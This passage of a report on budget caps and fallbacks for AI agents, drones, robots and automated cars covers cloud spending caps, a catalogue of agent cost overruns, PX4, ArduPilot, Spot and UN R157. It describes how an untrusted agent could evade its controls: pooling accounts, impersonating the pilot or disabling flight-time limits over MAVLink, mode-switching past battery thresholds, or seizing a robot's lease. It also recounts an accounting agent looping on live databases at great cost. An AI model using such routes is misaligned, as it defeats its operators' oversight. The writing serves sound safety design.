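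Davies' account had a spending cap of $1,400, but the bill was about $18,400, or about 13 times the cap. An operator should therefore test how quickly a provider's limit stops requests before relying on it, whatever the provider calls it.

Model providers' per-call limits, such as OpenAI's cap on reply length, do not limit total spending, because an agent can still make 10,000 calls with short replies.

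Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS) both introduced stricter spending limits in 2026 (Willison, 2026, *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*). Google's Spend Caps, which arrived in July, set a monthly limit on particular services within a project. AWS announced its version in September, at first for only a limited number of customers. When a project reaches its monthly limit, AWS pauses it for the rest of the month.

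Willison argues that every service that charges by use should have a hard cap by default, because AI agents make it easy to start software that costs money while its owner sleeps, and an email sent at midnight doesn't help someone who reads it in the morning. Customers could still remove the cap by ticking a box to accept the cost. Docker Agent, by contrast, has no budget unless users add one.

The main objection to a spending cap is that it can take a working service offline. A shop that suddenly becomes popular might reach its cap and start showing errors to customers. Willison expects most businesses and individuals to prefer errors to an unexpected bill of $10,000 or more.

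That is plausible for a personal project, but the harm an outage does varies a great deal. Attackers can also exploit a monthly pause. If someone makes a public service use up its budget on the second of the month, the service may stay offline for four weeks unless the owner raises the limit. So businesses that need to stay online have a good reason to opt out, but they still need limits on the individual agents they run.

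Putting each agent in its own account or project avoids much of this conflict. The company can then cap the agent without interrupting its website, and the fallback can run in a different account. If the accounts agent and its fallback shared a project, pausing the project would stop both just when the fallback was needed.

InfoQ (2026) recommends a separate AWS account for each agent's work. An account-wide rule can then block expensive computers and AI models that the agent has no reason to use. The operator can also set an alert for attempts to start a computer or call a model. According to InfoQ, this alert works when the attempt happens, whereas all of AWS's budget-based controls work "at invoice time".

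Khan takes a more favourable view of AWS's budget actions, which can automatically revoke access to models on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. They run on AWS's servers, where the agent's code cannot bypass them. Both assessments can be right, because an agent that cannot prevent the revocation may still spend the money before it happens. Budget actions also cannot divide a session's budget among several agents.

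A provider's cap also limits only the accounts it is set on. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google Cloud's security firm Mandiant, describes attackers who automatically register accounts and pool them to get around billing limits at AI providers. These attackers are people, but an agent that could open and pay for accounts could use the same method. The operator should therefore deny the agent payment details and the ability to register accounts.

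Even a monthly cap that works perfectly may be far too large for a single run. Suppose the accounts agent runs 600 times a month, with a limit of $5 per run. A monthly cap of $3,000 covers all the runs, but it lets one faulty run spend the full $3,000 and leave nothing for the other 599. The company still needs the $5 limit, with the monthly cap as a backup if that limit fails.

### Khan's catalogue of overruns

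Khan collected public reports of such failures from 2023 to April 2026. The catalogue has 110 entries from 21 software projects. Khan classifies 63 as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported a cost overrun with reproducible symptoms. Another 28 are gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for budget features, and 5 are borderline cases.

Khan also sorted all 110 entries by cause:

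| Cause | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Missing or misleading cost information | 22 | 9 |
| Growing input to the model | 13 | 7 |
| Storage that multiplies costs | 13 | 5 |
| No way to set a budget | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that multiply costs | 6 | 2 |

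These counts include the feature requests and acknowledged gaps, so they do not show what caused the 63 confirmed incidents. The categories also overlap. For instance, a retry loop can keep adding error messages to the model's input, which makes each new attempt more expensive.

A second person sorted the entries independently and agreed only moderately with Khan, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Their agreement on entries about cost information was higher, at 0.78. Khan treats the eight causes as exploratory.

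The entries describe varied failures. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the feature that summarises long conversations. In the framework Mastra, a component meant to observe an agent used up to 2 million tokens in a single call. In another case, one image, converted into text, needed 31 times the space available for the model's input.

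Khan argues that a spending cap would limit the cost of all eight kinds of failure without fixing their causes. The argument is convincing for retry loops, because each repetition uses more of the budget. It is weaker for the 22 entries about cost information, because a framework that undercounts spending may never trigger its cap.

Developers often fixed the faults quickly, sometimes on the day a user reported them, but Khan found no overrun in the catalogue that they had prevented before it cost at least one user money. This does not show that caps rarely work, because a collection of failures would seldom include successful caps. A user whose cap stops a loop at $5 has little reason to report it.

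### Why the catalogue cannot show how often overruns happen

Khan chose projects that offered some kind of cost or token limit, or that had a reported issue with an overrun in its title, and then searched for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". This is a sensible way to find failures, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The reports also don't include the total number of runs. The 63 incidents would mean agents were very unreliable if they came from a thousand runs, but not if they came from a billion.

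The catalogue covers popular projects with public, English-language issue lists. It leaves out commercial services that handle complaints privately and software that few people use. LangChain's projects account for 33 of the 110 entries, but this may reflect how many people use them and report problems. The number of entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but Khan does not take this as evidence that the problem is getting worse, because the use of agents also grew.

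To see whether the problem appeared without such a selective search, Khan examined 20 highly rated projects under the general term "LLM agent" and found possible overruns or related gaps in 12. This supports the conclusion that the same faults recur in independently developed projects, but not that 60 percent of agents overspend, because a single report was enough to count a project. Only Khan classified the reports, and most of the evidence consisted of a title and a first comment.

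The count of 63 confirmed incidents also depends on judgement, since a question such as "Can we control this cost?" may be a feature request or a complaint about a fault. When a second person classified the entries as fixed faults, unfixed faults, maintainers' comments or feature requests, agreement was high (kappa 0.84). But Khan made a separate editorial decision about how to divide the entries into 63 confirmed incidents and three other groups. A somewhat different count would not change the main finding, which depends on the same problems appearing in many projects.

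### The $50,000 accounting agent

The largest single loss that Khan describes is about $2,150. A case from September 2026 cost about $50,000, roughly 23 times as much. Pogorelec (2026) reported on the Mandiant study in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026) gives the details of the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* and credits them to that study.

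A global financial company gave an agent the job of reconciling anomalies in its accounting ledger, with direct access to read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000. It also disrupted live business transactions, though no attacker was involved.

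If the calls account for the whole bill, they cost an average of about $3.33 each:

$50,000 ÷ 15,000 ≈ $3.33

At that price, a $100 cap would have allowed 30 calls if the cost of each call was reserved beforehand. The agent made at least 250 calls a minute, so it would have reached the cap within about seven seconds. Checking the total after each call instead would have allowed about one more call, as long as the agent made its calls one at a time.

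The result is very different if spending takes ten minutes to appear in the count. The agent spent at least $50,000 ÷ 60, or about $833, a minute. When the count reached $100, another ten minutes of spending would already have taken place:

$100 + 10 × $833 ≈ $8,430

That is about 2,530 calls and more than 80 times the cap. The agent took less than an hour, so the real rate was higher and the overshoot would have been larger. If it spent the $50,000 in 40 minutes, for example, the total with a ten-minute delay would have been $12,600. Even at the slower rate, the count could lag by no more than about 0.7 seconds to keep the overshoot below $10. A control that takes eight hours to act would not have stopped the agent.

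Churchill recommends limiting both the rate of calls and the total. The rate limit gives people more time to notice a problem, but it does not end a loop. At ten calls a minute, the agent would still have spent about $2,000 in an hour and kept going. The limit on the total stops the agent even if nobody is watching.

Whether a $100 cap was realistic depends on how much the agent normally spent. At $3.33 a call, an ordinary run of 100 calls would cost $333, so a $100 cap would have stopped every such run before it finished. A $1,000 cap, about three times the cost of such a run, would still have prevented 98 percent of the bill if it had taken effect immediately.

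The disruption to live transactions is harder to assess because the agent could change the databases directly, and any of its first 30 calls might have led to a harmful change. Stopping it would also have left the corrupted record in place. Churchill's other suggestions deal with these problems: the agent should stop and ask for help when a tool fails, and it should only propose corrections for a person or another check to apply.

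A test that gave the agent a corrupted record and made its formatting tool fail could have exposed the loop before the company connected the agent to live data, provided the test had its own spending cap. Churchill argues that adversarial testing could not have found the fault, because nobody attacked the agent, but this is too pessimistic about testing in general.

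## Time and energy limits in drones, robots and automated vehicles

Flight software links its time and energy limits to a fallback that flies the drone home or lands it, because a drone that simply stopped would fall. An agent framework, by contrast, can end a run with an error and leave the next step to the developer.

### PX4's maximum flight time

PX4 is open-source autopilot software that runs on a drone's flight controller, the small computer that drives the motors. An AI agent that chooses where the drone goes can run on a second onboard computer and steer through PX4's Offboard mode. PX4 can then block the agent's commands, because they all pass through it on the way to the motors.

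The simplest budget is a maximum flight time, which the operator sets in seconds with the PX4 parameter `COM_FLT_TIME_MAX`. When the time since takeoff reaches the limit, PX4 switches to Return mode and the drone flies to its home position or another safe place, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. The limit is off by default. When it is on, PX4 sends a warning every minute starting at 90 percent of the limit, according to PX4's *Parameter Reference*.

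When the time limit expires, the drone still has to fly home. With a 20-minute limit, a drone six minutes away would land after 26 minutes, so it wouldn't make it home on a battery that lasts 25. According to PX4, the setting is for regulations that require an operator to abort a mission after a set time. It guards against running out of battery only if the operator has allowed for the longest possible return flight.

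### A threshold that moves with the drone

PX4's distance-aware return makes this allowance automatically. PX4 estimates how long the drone would need to get back from its current position, including the climb, descent and landing, and compares this with the flight time left in the battery. Pilots call the point at which an aircraft has just enough fuel to return "bingo fuel". PX4 also adds a safety margin. If *t* is the estimated return time in seconds, the return starts when

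remaining flight time ≤ 1.1·*t* + 100

The factor of 1.1 and the 100 seconds are the defaults of two parameters, `RTL_TIME_FACTOR` and `RTL_TIME_MARGIN`.

Suppose the battery lasts 25 minutes, the drone cruises at 5 metres per second, and the climb, descent and landing take a total of 60 seconds. From 3,000 metres away, the return takes 600 + 60 = 660 seconds. PX4 starts the return when 1.1 × 660 + 100 = 826 seconds of battery are left, 11 minutes and 14 seconds into the flight. If the estimate is right, the drone lands with 166 seconds of battery left. A headwind that slows it to 4 metres per second on the way back adds 150 seconds, which that margin covers. At 3.5 metres per second, the return takes 257 seconds longer than estimated, and the battery runs out before the drone lands.

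In the earlier rule for protecting a fallback's resources, *n* + *c* ≤ *B* − *R*, the reserve *R* was fixed. In PX4, the reserve grows as the drone flies away and shrinks as it comes back. If the estimates are accurate, the fallback has enough battery wherever it takes over. The restart timer in the helicopter experiment similarly depended on the machine's state.

The accounts agent's gate could also use a moving reserve that grows with the number of pending payments. But a drone's distance from home changes gradually, while a single tool call could add hundreds of payments to the queue. Before allowing an action, the gate would have to calculate the reserve needed after it, and refuse the action if the remaining time would not cover that reserve.

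Once the return has started, PX4 does not cancel it if the estimate of remaining flight time improves. This matters because the estimate, unlike the number of tool calls an agent has left, can increase during use. PX4 calculates it from the battery's charge and average current, so it rises when the drone starts to draw less current.

The operator can reduce the reserve by adding rally points, which are alternative landing places. In one return mode, the drone flies to the nearest rally point if it doesn't have enough battery to get home, according to PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)*. The distance-aware return then starts only when the battery is about to be too low to reach either home or that rally point.

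### When PX4 has no estimate

Without an estimate of the remaining flight time, the distance-aware return never triggers, and PX4 gives no warning. If PX4 measures the battery itself, it has no estimate unless the operator has entered the battery's capacity, which has no usable default. The return also fails to trigger if PX4 has no valid home position, or if the operator has loaded a mission and chosen either of two return modes that follow the mission's path. In all these cases the drone has only the ordinary battery failsafe, which acts at fixed charge levels. For an untrusted agent, refusing takeoff until PX4 can estimate the remaining flight time would be safer.

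PX4 can accept a remaining flight time from another component over MAVLink, the message format that drones and ground stations use. If that component is the computer running the agent, the agent is reporting on its own budget. With a second battery reading that the agent can't alter, a false report could bring the drone home early but could not delay its return, because PX4 uses the battery with the least time left.

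### Defaults, versions and overrides

PX4 has changed how operators turn on the distance-aware return. In version 1.17 it has its own parameter, `COM_FLTT_LOW_ACT`. That version's edition of PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* gives Return as the default, but the *Parameter Reference* gives a default of no action. In the current development version, the general battery setting, `COM_LOW_BAT_ACT`, controls it instead:

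- Option 3 turns on the distance-aware return. The drone also returns if its charge falls to a critical level, and lands immediately at a lower emergency level.
- Option 4 does the same, except that at the emergency level PX4 shuts off all its controllers and can release a parachute.
- The other options only warn the operator when the remaining time gets too short for the return.

The default option only warns, so an operator who upgrades PX4 should check the setting on the drone itself. By default, the development version won't arm the drone for takeoff if the charge is below the critical level, whereas version 1.17 leaves that check off.

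A pilot can override the return. After most failsafes trigger, PX4 holds the drone in place for five seconds by default, during which the pilot can switch to another flight mode. Moving the control sticks has no effect during the hold. After the hold, moving them normally gives the pilot control of a multicopter, unless PX4 is reacting to a critically low battery. The rule is stricter once the drone reaches its maximum flight time. A pilot can still fly it manually, but nobody can resume the mission or select any automatic mode except Return or Land.

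The rule for the maximum flight time doesn't mention Offboard mode, so it is unclear whether an agent on an onboard computer can use that mode to regain control. The operator should test this. PX4 also accepts mode changes from a ground station and stick movements sent over MAVLink. An agent that can send these messages may be able to impersonate the pilot, and if it can change parameters, it can turn off the time limit by setting it to −1. The operator can put a filter between the onboard computer and the flight controller that passes only steering commands, and blocks those too once the return has begun.

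### ArduPilot's fixed thresholds

The standard low-battery protection in ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, triggers when the voltage stays below a set value for more than ten seconds or when the estimated remaining capacity falls below a set amount, according to ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe*. It does not take distance into account. The default voltage threshold is 10.5 volts, and the suggested capacity threshold is 20 percent of a full battery. The recommended action is to return to the launch point.

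For the drone in the PX4 example, 20 percent of the battery provides about 300 seconds of flight. The table compares this with PX4's distance-aware return.

| Distance from home | Time needed to return | Time left when PX4 starts the return | Time left at a 20 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 120 s | 232 s | 300 s |
| 1,200 m | 300 s | 430 s | 300 s |
| 3,000 m | 660 s | 826 s | 300 s |

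At 300 metres, the fixed threshold ends the mission about a minute earlier than PX4 would. At 1,200 metres, it leaves just enough time to return. At 3,000 metres, the drone would run out of power six minutes before landing. An operator with a fixed threshold therefore has to limit how far the drone can fly or set the threshold high enough for a return from the farthest point.

A fixed threshold has the advantage of working without a home position or a prediction of the return flight. The drone still needs a good position estimate to fly back, and if it has none, ArduPilot lands it.

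ArduPilot also lets the operator set a second, lower battery threshold with its own action, such as landing immediately. The pilot can take back control after either action by changing the flight mode. After that, the first threshold does not trigger again until a reboot. This suits a pilot who has noticed the low battery and wants to choose a landing spot. But an untrusted onboard computer that could change modes could get past both thresholds by doing so only twice.

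### Spot's check-ins and leases

Boston Dynamics makes Spot, a four-legged robot that other companies can control with their own software. Its safety services react mainly when that software stops checking in. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* lets a program give the robot a policy, a list of actions to take if this happens. In the company's example, the robot records an event after 10 seconds without a check-in, starts walking back along its route after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. Each check-in resets the timer.

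These times leave the robot only ten seconds to walk back before its motors turn off. If it needs two minutes to reach a safe place, the operator has to reserve at least that long for the fallback between the two actions.

An older service on the Spot robot requires one or more outside programs to keep checking in to reset a timer. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, each check-in must return a number the robot sent earlier with all its binary digits flipped, and a wrong answer doesn't reset the timer. This guards against a stuck program that keeps repeating an old message, but any working program can calculate the answer, whatever its purpose. Since version 3.3 of Spot's software, operators have been able to run the robot without this service.

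A lease lets only one program at a time command the robot or a given part of it, such as the arm. If that program goes silent, its lease becomes "stale" and another program may acquire it, according to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*. Each new lease has a higher number, and the robot rejects commands that carry an older one. The accounts agent's handover needed this kind of fencing. If a keepalive policy belongs to a lease, the robot deletes the policy when it issues a newer lease, so the old program's silence can't shut off the motors while the fallback is using them.

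Like any watchdog timer, these check-ins protect against a crash or a lost connection, but they don't stop an agent from walking Spot aimlessly for hours as long as it keeps checking in.

An operator can turn these check-in timeouts into a time budget by having a separate, trusted program do the checking in. Suppose this program checks in every second for 20 minutes and then stops, and Spot is set to come to a controlled stop after 10 seconds without a check-in. The robot then begins to stop at the latest 20 minutes and 10 seconds into the run, even if the agent is still sending commands. It also stops if the trusted program crashes or the network fails, so a brief network fault can end a run with most of its budget left.

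The arrangement fails if the agent can also reach the safety services, because programs may add or remove policies at any time. Boston Dynamics also provides a command that forcibly takes the lease from its current owner, and says that only a person who knows what they are taking control from should use it. An agent with access to this command could take the robot back from the fallback. The agent should therefore reach Spot through a gateway that passes on only movement commands.

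### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

Shutting off Spot's motors abruptly makes the robot drop, according to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*. The company encourages developers to use a setting that makes the robot try to stop and sit before the power goes off. Changing the check-in service's configuration while the motors are running also cuts their power immediately. A robot on a staircase or next to a person could do more harm by falling than by standing still for a few more seconds.

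Cutting the power is worse for a drone in flight. PX4 warns that its kill switch makes the aircraft start to fall. If several failsafes trigger together, PX4 takes the most severe of their actions, so if one is set to return and another to land, the drone will land. Landing may be right over a field but not over a lake, so the operator has to choose these actions with the whole flight area in mind.

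Boston Dynamics also advises developers to send short movement commands and keep renewing them, so that the robot stops if their program fails. Short commands also help with a handover, because if each lasts half a second, the agent's last command can move the robot for at most half a second after the gate closes. A command to walk to the far end of a building could keep it moving much longer unless the fallback cancels it.

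### Handing a car back to its driver

In some automated cars, the first fallback is a person. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without further input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that separate opposing traffic and prohibit pedestrians and cyclists. The original rules limited them to 60 kilometres per hour, and the current ones allow up to 130. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations.

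The handover starts with a "transition demand", which prompts the driver to take over. The reason may be known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the planned route, or unexpected, such as roadworks or bad weather. If the driver has been using one of the car's screens for something other than driving, the screen switches off as soon as the demand begins. The driver can also take control at any time.

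If the driver doesn't respond in the time allowed, the system carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as stopping the car in its own lane, in the slowest lane or on the hard shoulder. It can also start this manoeuvre after a severe failure.

A car keeps moving while it waits for the driver to respond to a demand to take over. At 130 kilometres per hour, it covers about 36 metres every second. If the driver has ten seconds to respond and doesn't, and the car then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it travels 361 metres before braking and another 217 while braking. The demand therefore has to begin at least 578 metres before the point where the system can no longer drive. At 60 kilometres per hour the total is only 213 metres, so the reserve depends on the state of the machine, as it does for the drone's return.

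A person cannot react quickly enough to the most urgent dangers. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that a car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour needs about seven seconds and 130 metres to stop, so the system itself has to react if a stationary obstacle appears any closer.

Even for slower dangers, a design can't depend on how quickly drivers usually respond. A driver may have fallen asleep, or may grab the wheel quickly without yet understanding the traffic. The manoeuvre at the end of the demand makes the design safe in these cases because it doesn't need the driver.

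The gate cuts off the accounts agent before the fallback starts, but the car's system keeps driving until the driver takes over, because a moving car can't be left without a driver for ten seconds. The system giving up control therefore has to remain safe throughout the demand, and the regulation makes the same system responsible for the minimum risk manoeuvre. If the driving software were an untrusted AI model, a separate trusted controller would have to be able to stop the car.

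### Cutting off a planner's thinking

A budget can also make an agent act sooner without taking control away from it. *PACE* (Huang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language model that planned a robot's work in a simulated kitchen. The model wrote out its reasoning before each action. The reasoning took an average of 22 minutes per task, while the actions took about two minutes.

PACE lets the model plan the next action while the robot carries out the current one, and limits the reasoning to roughly what fits into that time. The token budget is

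*b* = *α*·((*t* − 0.2)·150 − 30)

where *t* is the duration of the current action in seconds. The model produces 150 tokens a second, and the formula sets aside 0.2 seconds for delays and 30 tokens for the model's answer. The factor *α* is normally 1, but rises to as much as 2 after failed actions and falls to 0.5 after successful ones. For a four-second action with *α* = 1, the budget is 540 tokens.

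The prompt states the model's reasoning budget. If the reasoning reaches 1.2 times that amount, the software inserts a marker that ends it, and the model has to choose an action based on whatever it has worked out so far. The same model stays in control throughout.

With this approach, the average task took 197 seconds, compared with 1,450 seconds for the model with unlimited reasoning and no overlap between thinking and acting. The model completed 10 of 100 tasks instead of 6, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

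The researchers also tested the two kinds of limit separately:

| Limit on reasoning | Tasks completed (of 100) | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1,450 s |
| Budget stated in the prompt | 9 | 678 s |
| Forced cutoff | 5 | 172 s |
| Both | 10 | 197 s |

The model often exceeded the budget in its prompt, so only the forced cutoff kept the time short. The numbers of completed tasks are too close to show which limit led to better plans. In another test, a fixed budget of 100 tokens per action led to 2 completed tasks, compared with 14 for a budget of 2,400.

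By Huang and colleagues' own figures, the model can break its time limits, although they describe the cutoff as a guarantee that it never does. For the four-second action, the cutoff comes at 648 tokens, which take 4.3 seconds to produce. After repeated failures it comes at 1,296 tokens, or 8.6 seconds. The robot spent an average of 62 seconds per task waiting for the model. Waiting does no harm in a simulated kitchen, but a drone that needed its next command within four seconds could crash.

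The cutoff also doesn't make the model's next action any safer. To turn it into a budget trigger, an operator would have to replace the forced choice with a fixed program, as in Sha's sorting example. In a kitchen, that program might switch off the stove and hold the robot's arm still.
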